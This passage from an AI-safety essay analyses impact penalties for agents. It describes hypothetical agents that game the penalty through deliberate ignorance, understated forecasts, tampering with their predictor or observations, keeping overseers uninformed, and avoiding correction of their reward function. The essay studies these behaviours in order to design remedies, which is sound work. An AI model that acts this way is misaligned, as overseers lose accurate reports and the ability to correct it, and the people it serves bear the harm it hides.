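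In *Weather Jiu-Jitsu*, Huang, Liu and Lall (2026) make the most ambitious proposal, which is to redirect dangerous weather with well-timed disturbances that the atmosphere then amplifies. In their earlier work on two toy models of the atmosphere, the control inputs were typically below 0.03% of the system's energy in one model and mostly below 2% in the other. In their experiments with Aurora, an AI weather model, disturbances at two or three places moved a simulated Hurricane Sandy (2012) by about 322 km. Similar disturbances made the 2021 Texas freeze about 10°C milder at its coldest and reduced the moisture carried by an atmospheric river, a long band of wet air, by about 5%.

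Huang (2026), in *Steering Tropical Cyclones Using Small Perturbations in an AI Weather Model*, studied the Sandy case in more detail. Huang chose three places in the Caribbean where neighbouring parcels of air were drifting apart quickly, and simulated cloud seeding there by turning 60% of the water vapour in moist air into ice, which releases heat. Other runs used different places or weaker disturbances.

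| Disturbance | Shift in the storm's position after 7 days |
|---|---|
| Three chosen Caribbean sites, 300 km radius | 361 km |
| Random Caribbean sites, same radius (average of five trials) | 98 km |
| Chosen Caribbean sites, 100 km radius | 18 km |
| Chosen Caribbean sites, 10 km radius | 0 km |
| Chosen Caribbean sites, near-realistic seeding strength | 9 km |
| Three Pacific sites, 2.5°C of warming over a wider area | 508 km |
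| Three Pacific sites, imitation cloud seeding | 579 km |

After five days, the main Caribbean disturbance had shifted the storm by only 36 km. Sandy was then entering a region where its exact position determined whether it would turn towards New Jersey or head out to sea, and two days later the shift had grown to 361 km. A reference model with a five-day horizon would therefore record a tenth of the shift recorded by a model with a seven-day horizon.

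The disturbances were small only compared with a hurricane. The main Caribbean run heated the air by 13–21°C at three altitudes, far more than cloud seeding can. Huang calls the work a "theoretical sensitivity analysis". Aurora doesn't explicitly enforce physical laws such as the conservation of energy, and its training data included Sandy. Huang found the best Pacific sites by first trying 25 places in the model. The method that had worked in the Caribbean did worse in the Pacific than the average site.

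In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) did the opposite and turned ordinary hurricanes into simulated disasters. They used NeuralGCM, a climate model that combines physical equations with machine learning, and repeatedly adjusted the starting conditions to produce a storm like Sandy. Hurricane Fiona passed well offshore of the eastern United States in 2022. In their altered simulation, it turned sharply west and reached the coast within two days. Its central pressure was 919 hPa, compared with Sandy's 940, and lower pressure means a stronger storm. Four other hurricanes gave similar results over two to four days.

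They also tried 1,000 random disturbances of about the same size on Fiona, and none came close to the same result. If a random disturbance had a 0.3% chance of producing such a storm, 95% of experiments this large would produce at least one. A reference model that treated the agent's disturbance as random would therefore put the chance of a disaster below about 0.3%, while the agent, which had searched for the disturbance, would expect a disaster. If the storm would flood 100,000 homes, foreseeable impact would be under 300 homes and foreseen impact would be close to 100,000. The gap would disappear if the reference model had the exact disturbance, the same starting data and the same simulator.

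This experiment also has severe limitations. The model's grid was too coarse to represent the core of a hurricane, although two versions with finer grids gave nearly the same landfall. The disturbances changed temperatures and winds across a large part of the atmosphere, and the paper includes no method for producing them.

In both experiments, the simulation started from exactly known conditions. In *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* (2025), Sawada, Minamide and colleagues object that most earlier work on storm control assumed unlimited predictability in this way. Their controller had only noisy measurements of an invented cyclone and imperfect forecasts one hour ahead. Every hour for three days, it used 100 parallel forecasts to decide where to remove water vapour from the lowest layer of air. It settled on places about 250 km from the storm's centre, and the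 storm weakened. According to the University of Osaka's *Exploring the feasibility of typhoon control* (2026), the central pressure rose by about 3 hPa and the strongest winds fell by about 5 metres per second.

The university says the removal is under 1% of the original vapour in that layer, but that this is still too large to be practical. Sawada and colleagues estimate that it would require cutting evaporation from the sea surface by 25–50%. The controller failed when they restricted it to the fewest places. They tested only one storm and used the same simulator for both the storm and the forecasts, so nobody knows how often the method would succeed.

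This controller managed with much less information than the agent in the parity puzzle had, because it could correct its errors every hour. That weakens, but doesn't refute, the argument that chaos protects us by making the necessary knowledge unobtainable. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* uses chaos theory to argue that even a superintelligence would do some tasks badly. Kuroki, Hashimoto and colleagues write that there is still no established way to design small, local disturbances that reliably steer chaotic flows like the weather.

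An agent that wanted to exploit a weak reference model would probably find easier targets than hurricanes. In Filan's version of the election breakfast, the agent only needs to know that biscuits will change Charlie's vote.

### Charging the larger figure

One reply is to calculate both figures and charge the agent for the larger:

R = max(foreseen impact, foreseeable impact)

| Act | Foreseen | Foreseeable | R |
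|---|---|---|---|
| Flushing the water main | 2 households | 20 households | 20 |
| Flipping the bit to cause a hurricane | 1,000 homes | 12 homes | 1,000 |

This rule has an advantage over strengthening the reference model. If the reference model had access to all 20 bits, the deliberate hurricane would count in full, but so would the 1,000 homes destroyed by an agent that flipped its bit with no idea what would follow. The larger-of-two rule counts only 12 homes toward that agent's impact, and counts all 1,000 only if the agent foresaw the hurricane.

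But the designers need to know what the agent foresaw. That is easy if the agent plans with a separate world model whose forecasts they can read. It is much harder with a language model, whose forecasts may exist only as patterns inside the network or as statements about its plans. If the agent loses points for admitting foresight, it has a reason to understate what it expects, so its statements are weak evidence.

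Sometimes the agent has made no long-range forecast for the designers to find. The storm controller looked ahead one hour at a time and never predicted the state of the cyclone three days later. Its 72 adjustments raised the pressure by an average of about 0.04 hPa each. If the reference model also looked just an hour ahead, both figures would be small for every adjustment and neither would include any effects that grew later. To estimate those effects, the designers would have to run the agent's world model forward to the penalty's full time horizon, including the adjustments the agent would go on to make.

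The rule also overestimates impact when the forecasts are noisy. Suppose an act's true expected impact is 20, and each of the two forecasts is independently 10 too high or 10 too low with equal probability. The larger forecast is then 30 with probability 3/4 and 10 otherwise, for an average of 25.

Better knowledge also cannot lower the penalty below the foreseeable figure. A water agent that has inspected the pipe and found it safe to flush is still penalized for an impact on 20 households. Passing its inspection results to the reference model would fix that, if the model could interpret them.

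### Judging the whole policy

An overseer may be able to predict the outcome of an agent's behaviour without predicting any of its individual acts. Armstrong remarked that if he played Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, he could predict little about the game except that he would lose. A penalty could use this kind of prediction if it applied to the agent's policy, the rule that determines what the agent does in every situation, instead of to one act at a time.

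Suppose the reference model in the parity puzzle still has no access to the bits, but its designers have built in the facts that the agent can see them all and wants a hurricane. The model now predicts a hurricane with certainty, compared with a 50.6% chance if the agent's bit stays at 0. The change in probability is 0.494, about 43 times the figure for a single flip.

If we judged each act separately by the agent's own forecasts, the average impact would be the same. On 50.6% of occasions a hurricane would form anyway, so the agent leaves its bit alone and its foreseen impact is 0. On the other 49.4% it flips the bit and its foreseen impact is 1, so the average is again 0.494. Judging the policy gives the right total without anyone having to read the agent's forecasts.

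Armstrong and Levinstein's formula already works on this level, but with the agent's own probabilities instead of an outside model's.

The reference model needs information about the agent's goals and its ability to achieve them. Everyone knew that Deep Blue was trying to win at chess, and its past games showed how well it played. A newly trained agent may have goals its designers don't know about and abilities nobody has tested. If the reference model assumes that nobody can steer a hurricane, it will predict a 50.6% chance with or without the agent. The storm simulations make that assumption less safe, but they don't provide a probability to use instead.

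Armstrong suggested a way to deal with the unknown goal. If an AI has a low impact, knowing its goal shouldn't help much in predicting the world, so designers could compare the reference model's predictions for several possible goals. In the puzzle, the predicted chance of a hurricane would be 100% if the agent wanted one and 0% if it didn't, which shows how much control it has. But an agent that could control the weather and only wanted to flush pipes would get the same result, because the comparison measures what the agent could do with different goals rather than the impact it will have with its actual goal.

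Designers could also run the policy many times in a simulator and count the hurricanes. This works only if the simulator includes the fine details the agent would exploit in the real world. In a coarse simulator without butterfly effects, the agent couldn't cause a hurricane, so a dangerous policy would look safe.

Even an accurate test can miss an agent that redistributes harm. If the agent caused hurricanes on days that suited it and prevented an equal number on other days, a count of hurricanes would show no change, much as in Krakovna's sushi example.

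### Looking for the aim inside the agent

Filan was most hopeful about examining the system itself. He wanted tools that could detect when an AI is deliberately optimising a part of the world its designers don't want it to care about, such as who will be alive in the distant future. Overseers who couldn't work out which setting of the bit causes a hurricane might still be able to see that the agent was choosing the setting to cause one. Such tools would also distinguish deliberate butterfly effects from accidental ones, which comparing outcomes can't do.

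He acknowledged a major drawback, which is that explaining how something inside a mind refers to something in the world may take several philosophical advances and a better understanding of optimisation. The storm controller avoids this difficulty because its programmers wrote its target, a central pressure of 960 hPa, into the code. A trained neural network might not contain anything so easy to identify.

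Finding that an agent represents the weather wouldn't show that it is trying to change the weather. A water agent that waits for a dry day before flushing a pipe also has to represent rain and plan around it. Researchers could try editing the agent's world model so that it predicts its acts have no effect on the weather. An agent that was only waiting for a dry day would behave as before, while one that was trying to change the rain would lose its reason to act.

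That test requires a world model that researchers can find and edit. It may also miss behaviour that an agent has learned without planning it. In Farquhar and colleagues' loan experiment, for instance, the model that hid nationality in its tone needn't have represented this as a goal. An agent trained on many simulated storms could also learn which nudges work without forming a plan that an inspector could find.

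## How an agent can score lower by knowing less

The bit-flipping agent in the parity puzzle gained from knowing more than the reference model. When the penalty uses foreseen impact, an agent can also gain from knowing less, because its own forecast sets the penalty. If it doesn't find out whether an act will do good or harm, the two possibilities can cancel in its forecast, giving the act a measured impact of zero even though it is certain to do one or the other.

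This doesn't contradict the well-known theorem in decision theory that information is always worth having if getting it takes no resources, because a penalty on foreseen impact breaks one of the theorem's assumptions.

### Why free information is normally worth having

In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why anyone should prefer a probability that uses more evidence to one that uses less, if both are correct given the evidence they use. The statistician I. J. Good replied ten years later in *On the Principle of Total Evidence*. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, state Good's theorem as the claim that a rational agent will make any free and relevant observation before choosing an act. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

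The proof is short. Suppose an observation has several possible results, and result k has probability pₖ. Let Vₖ(a) be the expected utility of act a given result k. An agent that doesn't look has to choose one act for all the results, so the best it can expect is

max over a of Σ pₖVₖ(a)

An agent that looks first can choose the best act for each result, so it can expect

Σ pₖ (max over a of Vₖ(a))

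The second figure can't be lower, because an agent that looked could still do what it would have done without looking. Ahmed and Salow compare this to a government that may set a different tax regime in each state. By its own measure, it does at least as well as a government that has to apply one regime everywhere. Likewise, Jill's unread file was worth up to 30 to her because it could change which drug she gave.

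Good assumed that the agent updates its probabilities in the standard way and maximises expected utility, and that looking doesn't affect the events that decide the payoffs. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, a philosophy blog post, points out that he also assumed learning a fact doesn't change how much an act is worth in a given state of the world. Its simplest counterexample is a reader who would rather have a crime novel than a biography, but would prefer the biography if she knew who the novel's villain was. She sensibly refuses a free plot summary, because knowing the villain would make the novel worth less to her even though the villain is the same person either way.

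The theorem can fail in other ways. Ahmed and Salow imagine an unmarked clock with 60 hand positions, where a glance shows the position only to within one place. If the hand is at 53, the viewer learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those numbers are even, so she will pay 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 on an even number, and lose. If the hand is at an even number, she will turn down the same bet, which she would have won. She would do better not to look, though philosophers dispute whether this is the right account of what a glance tells her.

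Agents that guard against the worst case can also have reason to avoid information. *When Ignorance is Bliss* (2014) shows that an agent that minimises its worst expected loss separately after each observation would sometimes pay to avoid observing. *Can free evidence be bad?* finds more generally that Good's theorem doesn't extend to agents with imprecise beliefs, such as the people in Greaves's account who hold several sets of probabilities.

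The problem with impact penalties arises even without these complications, when an agent has precise probabilities and perfectly accurate instruments.

### When beliefs set the penalty

When an agent is penalized for foreseen impact, its task score u depends on what happens in the world, but the penalty R depends on what its world model predicted when it acted. Two agents could flush the same pipe with the same result and get different scores because they predicted different consequences.

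Suppose an agent could make an inspection before a single act. Let dₖ be the difference from the baseline that it would predict after seeing result k, and let pₖ be the probability it gives that result. If the agent is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often things happen, then its forecast without the inspection is the average of the forecasts it might make afterwards, Σ pₖdₖ. If it expected the inspection to raise its forecast on average, it should have raised the forecast already.

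With an absolute-value penalty, the agent's impact without the inspection is

| Σ pₖdₖ |

and its expected impact with the inspection is

Σ pₖ | dₖ |

If an agent adds up positive and negative differences before removing their signs, the differences can cancel, so the total can't exceed the one it would get by removing the signs first.

The same holds for any convex function, meaning one whose graph never rises above a straight line drawn between two of its points. Jensen's inequality, a standard result about such functions, says that

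f(Σ pₖdₖ) ≤ Σ pₖ f(dₖ)

If the penalty is convex, information that a calibrated agent gains before a given act can raise the expected penalty but not lower it. Squared differences are convex, and so are total variation distance and the largest gap between two sets of probabilities, which Armstrong and Levinstein use. Under their formula, variables that the agent can't predict add little to R, so the agent can lower the penalty if it can choose what it is able to predict.

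A penalty with a ceiling isn't convex, so knowing more can lower the agent's average penalty. Suppose R equals the size of the predicted difference up to a maximum of 0.1, and an act will make a difference of either 0 or 0.2 with equal probability. Without an inspection, the agent predicts a difference of 0.1 and gets an R of 0.1. With an inspection, it gets an R of either 0 or the maximum of 0.1, for an average of 0.05.

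The inequality applies to a fixed act, but information can also lead an agent to choose a better act, which is the benefit Good's theorem describes. Whether the agent benefits from looking depends on which effect is larger.

### The unlabelled valve

Suppose a maintenance agent has to turn a valve to finish a job worth 1, and μ is 5. The town has lost the plan of its pipes, and two layouts are equally likely. If nobody turns the valve, the water supply has a 50% chance of contamination. Turning it raises the chance to 90% under one layout and lowers it to 10% under the other. The agent can find out which layout the pipes have by lifting a cover, which takes no time or resources.

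If the cover stays shut, the agent predicts a 50% chance of contamination whether or not it turns the valve, so R is 0 and turning the valve scores 1. If the agent lifts the cover, it will predict that turning the valve changes the chance of contamination by 0.4, up or down. Turning the valve then scores 1 − 5 × 0.4 = −1, so the agent leaves the valve alone and scores 0. It would therefore give up almost the whole value of the job to keep the cover shut.

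If the agent that never looks turns 1,000 such valves, about 500 supplies are contaminated, the same number as if it had done nothing. Turning the valves adds 200 contaminated supplies under the harmful layout and prevents 200 under the helpful one. An agent that looked and turned only the helpful valves would reduce the total to 300, but the absolute-value penalty deters this because it counts an improvement as impact.

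The obvious fix is to count only increases in contamination. The next table compares this fix with the original penalty and with a penalty that uses the signed change, so that a reduction earns credit.

| What R counts | Score without looking | Score after looking, harmful layout | Score after looking, helpful layout | Average after looking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any change | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Increases only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
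| Signed change | 1 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |

A measure that counts only increases makes the incentive weaker but more harmful. Now the agent that looks behaves as the town would want, with 300 contaminated supplies per 1,000 valves. The agent that doesn't look still turns every valve, with 500 contaminated supplies per 1,000 valves, and gets twice the score.

Only the signed change makes it worthwhile for the agent to look. The signed change is linear, so averaging the forecasts before or after calculating the penalty gives the same result. The expected score then depends only on what happens in the world, and Good's theorem applies. But the signed change also lets an agent offset harm in one place with benefits in another, as Arbital's cancer-curing agent did.

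A heavier penalty doesn't help. With the absolute-value version, the gain from not looking is 0.4μ until μ reaches 2.5, and stays at 1 for larger values. A designer who raised μ from 0.5 to 2.5 to make the agent more careful would increase that gain from 0.2 to 1.

The two layouts don't have to be equally likely. At μ = 5, turning the valve without looking scores above 0 when the probability of the harmful layout is between 25% and 75%. An agent that is 70% sure the valve will do harm predicts a rise in contamination of 0.7 × 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.16. Turning the valve still scores 1 − 5 × 0.16 = 0.2, while looking leads to a score of 0. Over 1,000 such valves, the town would have about 160 more contaminated supplies than if the agent had done nothing.

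### When the effects can't cancel

Not looking helps a calibrated agent only if the possible effects have opposite signs. If an act can only do harm, and inspection would show how much, the absolute value of the average equals the average of the absolute values. Looking is then worthwhile, because it leaves the expected penalty for the act unchanged and may help the agent choose a better one.

In the water-main example, suppose the agent's estimate of a 2% chance of fouling 100 households is calibrated, because one main in ten has loose sediment and a 20% chance of fouling them, while the other nine carry no risk. With u = 10 and μ = 1, an agent that never reads the gauges scores 10 − 2 = 8 on every main. An agent that reads them scores 10 on each of the nine safe mains and 0 on the tenth, which it leaves alone, for an average of 9.

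Ignoring the readings could raise the agent's score only if the 2% figure were wrong. If every main really had a 20% chance of fouling, the mistaken agent would score 8 on each flush, while an accurate one would flush nothing and score 0.

The mistaken agent can't plan to benefit in this way, because it expects the readings to confirm what it already believes. But training could still produce the bias. If developers let the agent calculate R itself and then reward it for a high total score, versions that underestimate their effects will score higher, and training will favour them even if they don't know their forecasts are too low. The agent with the unlabelled valve, by contrast, can have an accurate model of the world and still work out in advance that looking will lower its score.

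### Ways of knowing less

Besides leaving the cover shut, an agent can open it and not think about what it sees. It might have the plan of the pipes stored on its own disk and never work out what the plan implies for the valve. Good's theorem applies here too because, as Torsell explains, Good treated a person's existing evidence as a kind of record, and consulting the record as one more observation. An agent with a penalty on foreseen impact has the same reason not to consult its records as not to lift the cover.

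Deliberate ignorance is harder to detect when an agent skips a calculation than when it never looks at the evidence. A log can show that an agent never opened a file. But every calculation takes computing time, so an agent that opened the file and skipped the calculation might only have been saving that time. One omission isn't enough to conclude that it was avoiding the answer.

A forecast that covers too short a period leaves out later effects, even when the agent is certain of them. Naiff and Goel point out that the window has to be long enough to include delayed effects, and that an agent which plans over a fixed number of steps can still have an impact after the last one. Suppose the agent can line a pipe with either of two coatings. Each will eventually fail and contaminate the water of 20 households, one after five days and the other after 30. With a one-week window, R is 20 for the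 first coating and 0 for the second. An agent that sets its own window could choose one that ends before the damage starts. If the designers set the window, the agent could still choose the coating that fails later.

An agent could also change the predictor itself, which is why Armstrong and Levinstein worried about changes to P′. R isn't an ordinary utility function, because the agent calculates it from its own estimates. Armstrong and Levinstein cite Steve Omohundro's argument that goals of this kind are unstable, because an agent with such a goal will try to change it if it can. Naiff and Goel assume that the agent doesn't tamper with its world model to cheat itself. They compare the problem to reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with whatever calculates its reward.

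In 2011, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau described a "delusion box" that sits between an agent and the world and lets the agent rewrite its own observations. They argued that an agent would use the box if it sought reward, pursued a goal defined by its observations, or tried to predict its observations correctly. An agent seeking knowledge would not, because it learns nothing from an observation it wrote itself. An agent with an impact penalty could set the box to show clean water whatever it did to the pipes.

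Whether an agent that plans ahead would tamper depends on how it evaluates the plan. Suppose it could replace its predictor with one that always gives 0, and then flush a water main. The flush is worth u = 10, and the agent now expects it to foul the water of 20 households. If μ is 1 and the agent evaluates the plan with its present predictor, the flush scores 10 − 20 = −10, so it has no reason to tamper. If it uses the output that the replacement will give at the time of the flush, the same plan scores 10. The formula U = u − μR doesn't specify which prediction the agent should use.

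An impact measure could also depend on a person's beliefs. *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, an online essay, explains impact as a change in how well people can achieve what they want. One reader commented that an AI would have a reason to deceive people if it preserved what they believe they can achieve instead of what they really can. Another imagined a driver who is about to realise that he is heading for a cliff. The AI would distract him because the realisation would lower his estimate of his prospects. Similarly, if R used a human overseer's forecasts, the agent could lower the penalty by keeping the overseer uninformed.

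### Experiments with people

People have often avoided free information in experiments structured much like the valve example. In the best-known one, which Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang published in 2007, a participant chose between two ways of dividing money with a stranger. In the ordinary version, option A gave the participant $6 and the stranger $1, while option B gave them $5 each. 74% of participants chose B.

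In another version, there was a 50% chance that the stranger's payments had been swapped between the two options. Participants could find out for free by pressing a button.

| Option | Participant gets | Stranger gets if not swapped | Stranger gets if swapped | Stranger's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $6 | $1 | $5 | $3 |
| B | $5 | $5 | $1 | $3 |

Before pressing the button, a participant can expect the stranger to get $3 on average from either option. The predicted difference is 0, as it was for the valve, although the choice will certainly change the stranger's payment by $4. In this version, 44% of participants didn't press the button. Among participants whose payments hadn't been swapped, and who therefore faced the same choice as in the ordinary version, only 38% chose B.

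That experiment was small, but many others have repeated its basic design. *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined 56 results from such experiments, covering 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people. On average, 40% of participants avoided easily available information about how their choices would affect others. Altruistic behaviour was 15.6 percentage points lower when participants could avoid the information than when they received it automatically.

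Vu and colleagues found the evidence consistent with people looking for an excuse to be selfish and still think well of themselves. Good's theorem doesn't apply to a participant with this motive, because she cares about her own beliefs as well as the money. An agent could behave the same way without a self-image, because the formula for R makes its score depend on its beliefs. But the experiments can't show how often a trained agent would find and use this strategy.

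### Tests on language models

Nobody appears to have tested directly whether an agent with an impact penalty avoids information to lower that penalty. In the closest experiment, reported in *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, Tafveez (2026) asked four language models to decide whether to launch a product, such as a fraud detector or a system for a hospital. A model could launch immediately or inspect safety evidence first. A successful launch earned 100 points, a failure after launch lost 150, and cancelling earned 0. Across 900 scenarios, Tafveez varied the probability and severity of a problem, the cost of inspecting and the way the prompt described the evidence.

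When the prompt offered a named safety report, Claude Opus 4.8 inspected it in 96.3% of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 72.3%, GPT-5.5 in 68.4% and o3 in 48.3%. The severity of the problem had a large effect on this rate, and its probability had a much smaller one. For o3, the rate rose from 15% for negligible problems to 89% for severe ones. Raising the chance of a problem from 10% to 70% raised the rate by at most 21 percentage points for any model.

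The models therefore didn't follow the arithmetic behind Good's theorem very closely, although they usually explained their choices in terms of expected value. If every problem led to a failed launch unless the model found it first, inspecting would raise the expected score by 150 points times the probability of a problem, before any deduction for inspecting. This gain is 15 points at 10% and 105 at 70%. With a 30-point deduction, a model that maximised its expected score would never inspect at 10% and always inspect at 70%.

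A further test, on 50 selected scenarios, separated the cost of inspecting from the duties that a finding might create. These are the shares of runs in which each model inspected:

| Condition | GPT-5.5 | o3 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free, no duty to act on findings | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Free, with a duty that might delay or cancel the launch | 100% | 40% | 100% | 90% |
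| Costs 60 points, no duty | 33% | 18% | 72% | 32% |

When Tafveez kept the duty but removed the possibility of cancellation, the rate rose back to 86% for o3 and 96% for Sonnet. Tafveez concludes that the models were mostly reacting to the cost of inspecting and the threat to their payoff, not to the burden of knowing. This weakens the comparison with the people who left the button alone. The distinction matters less for an impact penalty, because the agent with the unlabelled valve isn't averse to knowledge either. It keeps the cover shut only because knowing would lower its score. The 40% rate for o3 suggests that at least one model will pass up free evidence in a somewhat similar situation.

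Other results from the study suggest the opposite. In the main set of scenarios, one condition included a warning that asking for the report would trigger a mandatory review, which might cancel the project. Three of the models then inspected nearly every time, and o3 also inspected more often. Adding a duty to an inspection with a 60-point penalty raised GPT-5.5's inspection rate from 33% to about 50%, and Opus's from 72% to over 90%. Tafveez suggests that the wording may have made inspection look like a required procedure, but the experiment didn't isolate this effect.

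A classifier found no case of a model giving strategic ignorance as its reason for skipping the evidence. It was likely to miss such cases, because it labelled any explanation that contained a comparison "expected value", and every prompt supplied numbers to compare. The explanations were also an unreliable guide to behaviour. Sonnet nearly always mentioned an increase in the probability of a problem, but it changed its decision in only 30% of the cases selected for that test. The study also gave every model an explicit choice to inspect, so it doesn't show whether a model would notice unprompted that something was missing.

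In ordinary computer work, ignoring evidence of harm may be a bigger problem than failing to look for it. *SEAM* (2026) studied agents that operate a computer through its screen, in tasks where the evidence of harm was on one of the pages. The agents usually reached that page and went ahead anyway. More information wouldn't have made these agents safer unless they also acted on it.

Models also set aside information they already have. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) asked models how much weight to give a person's report. They treated the report as worthless in 13% of sessions when the prompt didn't describe the person. Where the gap was widest, they declined to assess 46% of reporters described as Black and 9% of those described as white, although they trusted the Black reporters slightly more when they did assess them. Developers train models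 not to let race influence their answers, and a model can comply by ignoring the person's evidence. The problem got worse when the models reasoned for longer or when the prompt warned them about it.

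## Removing the reward for ignorance

The agent with the unlabelled valve keeps the cover shut because its penalty depends on its own forecast. Designers can remove that dependence in several ways, including through their choice of predictor and how they train the agent.

The calculations below use the penalty that counts only increases in contamination, with the weight μ still at 5. Under that penalty, turning the valve without looking scores 1 and looking first averages 0.5, although looking would cut contaminated supplies from 500 to 300 per 1,000 valves. A remedy works if it makes looking the better choice for the agent as well as for the town.

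### A forecast from outside the agent

Designers can calculate R with a reference model that the agent cannot influence. The value of R depends on whether that model includes the plan of the pipes.

| Source of the forecast | Score without looking | Average score after looking | Contaminated supplies per 1,000 valves |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | 1 | 0.5 | 500 |
| Reference model without the plan | 1 | 1 | 500 |
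| Reference model with the plan | 0 | 0.5 | 300 |

Without the plan, the reference model predicts no change in contamination, so R is 0 for every valve. Lifting the cover no longer lowers the agent's score, but it doesn't raise it either, and the agent will turn a valve that it knows to be harmful. With the plan, R is 0.4 for a harmful valve whether or not the agent has looked. An agent that turns valves without looking then scores 1 − 5 × 0.2 = 0 on average, while one that looks can avoid the harmful valves. The penalty now depends on the pipes instead of the agent's beliefs, so Good's theorem applies again.

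The model's evidence has to come from a source the agent doesn't control. If the model uses only the agent's log, the agent can keep evidence out of it by leaving the cover shut. The agent might also falsify the evidence. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) distinguishes tampering with the function that calculates a reward from tampering with that function's inputs. One of its hypothetical examples is a self-driving car that exploits a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to have arrived.

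If the agent must have access to the predictor, designers can have the agent judge every plan with its current predictor. This removes the motive to install a predictor that always gives 0. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed this approach for reward functions in 2007.

But the agent may then want to keep its present predictor, even if it makes mistakes. The 2019 paper illustrates this with a grid world in which an agent should collect diamonds but starts with a reward function that favours rocks. Visiting the user would correct the function. An agent that takes future changes to the function into account avoids the user and collects rocks. An agent that plans as if its present function will always apply has no reason to avoid the user, so its function is corrected and it collects diamonds. These are deductions about ideal agents, and the paper leaves experiments to later work.

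### Keeping the penalty out of what the agent learns

Designers who want to use the agent's own forecast can train its world model separately. Only prediction errors then change the world model, and the total score U changes only the part of the agent that picks actions. This removes the pressure towards falsely low forecasts. It doesn't make the agent open the cover, because 50% is an accurate forecast for an agent that hasn't looked.

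Adding a reward for accuracy to the agent's score would be a mistake. A forecast of 50% has an average squared error of 0.25. An agent that looks and then turns the valve can forecast 90% or 10%, which reduces the error to 0.09. If it looks but leaves the valve alone, the chance of contamination is still 50% and the error stays at 0.25. The reward would therefore encourage the agent to turn even harmful valves, because turning them makes the water easier to predict.

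Causal influence diagrams help locate the problem. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses them to work out what an agent has reason to learn or control. Each diagram has a node for the agent's decision, nodes for the scores it tries to raise, and nodes for everything else that matters. An arrow means one thing directly affects another, and the arrows into the decision show what the agent knows when it chooses.

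A variable has value of information if adding an arrow from it to the decision would raise the best expected score the agent can achieve. In one example, a university predicts applicants' grades. An applicant's high school has value of information because it affects their education, which affects their grades, but gender has none because it is not connected to grades in the diagram. A variable can have value of information only if it provides information about a score the decision affects, beyond what the agent's other observations provide.

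By this definition, value of information is never negative, since the agent can ignore the new arrow. Lifting the valve cover adds a second route, though, from the layout through the agent's forecast to R. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) distinguishes the decision value of information from its incentive value, and the terms fit this case:

- The decision value of looking is 0.5, because the agent can skip the half of the valves where turning would score −1.
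- The incentive value is −1, because looking raises the average penalty for turning every valve from 0 to 0.2, and μ is 5.

Together they explain the fall from 1 to 0.5.

Everitt and colleagues also show that an agent can have a reason to control a variable only if the diagram has a path from the decision through that variable to a score. In *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, Carey (2024) points out that an impact penalty creates such a path. For example, a recommender system penalized for changes in its users' opinions has a reason to keep those opinions from changing. When R uses foreseen impact, it measures the agent's forecast, so the agent has a reason to keep that forecast from changing.

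Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose cutting such paths. Designers choose a "delicate" part of the world, Z, that the agent shouldn't use as a means to its goal. They then score each action a as

U(a, Z under the default action)

Everything else responds to the agent's action, but Z takes the value it would have had if the agent had taken a standard action. The agent therefore gets no reward for changing Z.

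This was tested in a small grid world where an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way gives a reward of 1 and the short way gives 10, but a person is blocking the short way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and gets 10. With the person's position as Z, the agent takes the long way because its objective treats the short way as still blocked. If the person falls in for another reason, the agent uses the short way.

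They also simulated a recommender system whose users grow more interested in whatever it shows them. Treating users' preferences as delicate slowed their drift without much loss of accuracy, and added less than 15% to the training time. The preferences still drifted, since even random recommendations changed them. The method removes the incentive to change Z, but Z can still change, so the method is safe only if Z is unlikely to go wrong by accident.

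For the valve, Z is the agent's forecast. If the default action is to leave the cover shut, R is 0 and the agent behaves as it did with a reference model that lacked the plan. If the default is to lift the cover, R uses the forecast the agent would have made after looking, and looking is worth 0.5. Designers still have to decide how much the agent ought to know, but they now do so by choosing the default action. They also need to work out what the agent would have seen. Beyond a single step, this usually requires a simulator or extra assumptions.

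A ban on deleting information can make the agent less willing to learn, though it seems simpler. *Agents Need Not Know Their Purpose* (2024) describes an agent that loses points for learning about a hidden part of its own utility function and cannot delete anything from its memory. Since the loss would be permanent, the agent avoids working out the hidden part. A valve agent with the same ban would have one more reason not to look, because it couldn't forget what it saw.

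### Charging for the inquiry the agent skipped

Negligence law offers a way to decide when an agent should have looked. In January 1944, the barge *Anna C* broke loose from a pier in New York and sank with its cargo of flour while its attendant was away. Judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, had to decide whether the barge's owner should have kept someone aboard. He held that an owner must take a precaution if

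B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident without it, and L is the loss the accident would cause.

The precaution for the valve is to lift the cover and leave harmful valves alone. Suppose lifting the cover lowers the agent's score by c. The burden is then c + 0.5, because half the jobs, each worth 1, go undone. The expected loss is 0.5 × 0.4 × 5 = 1, so Hand's rule requires the agent to look whenever c is below 0.5. If the agent skips a required inspection, R is whatever the inspection would have revealed. The agent then scores 0 on average if it turns valves without looking, and 0.5 − c if it looks.

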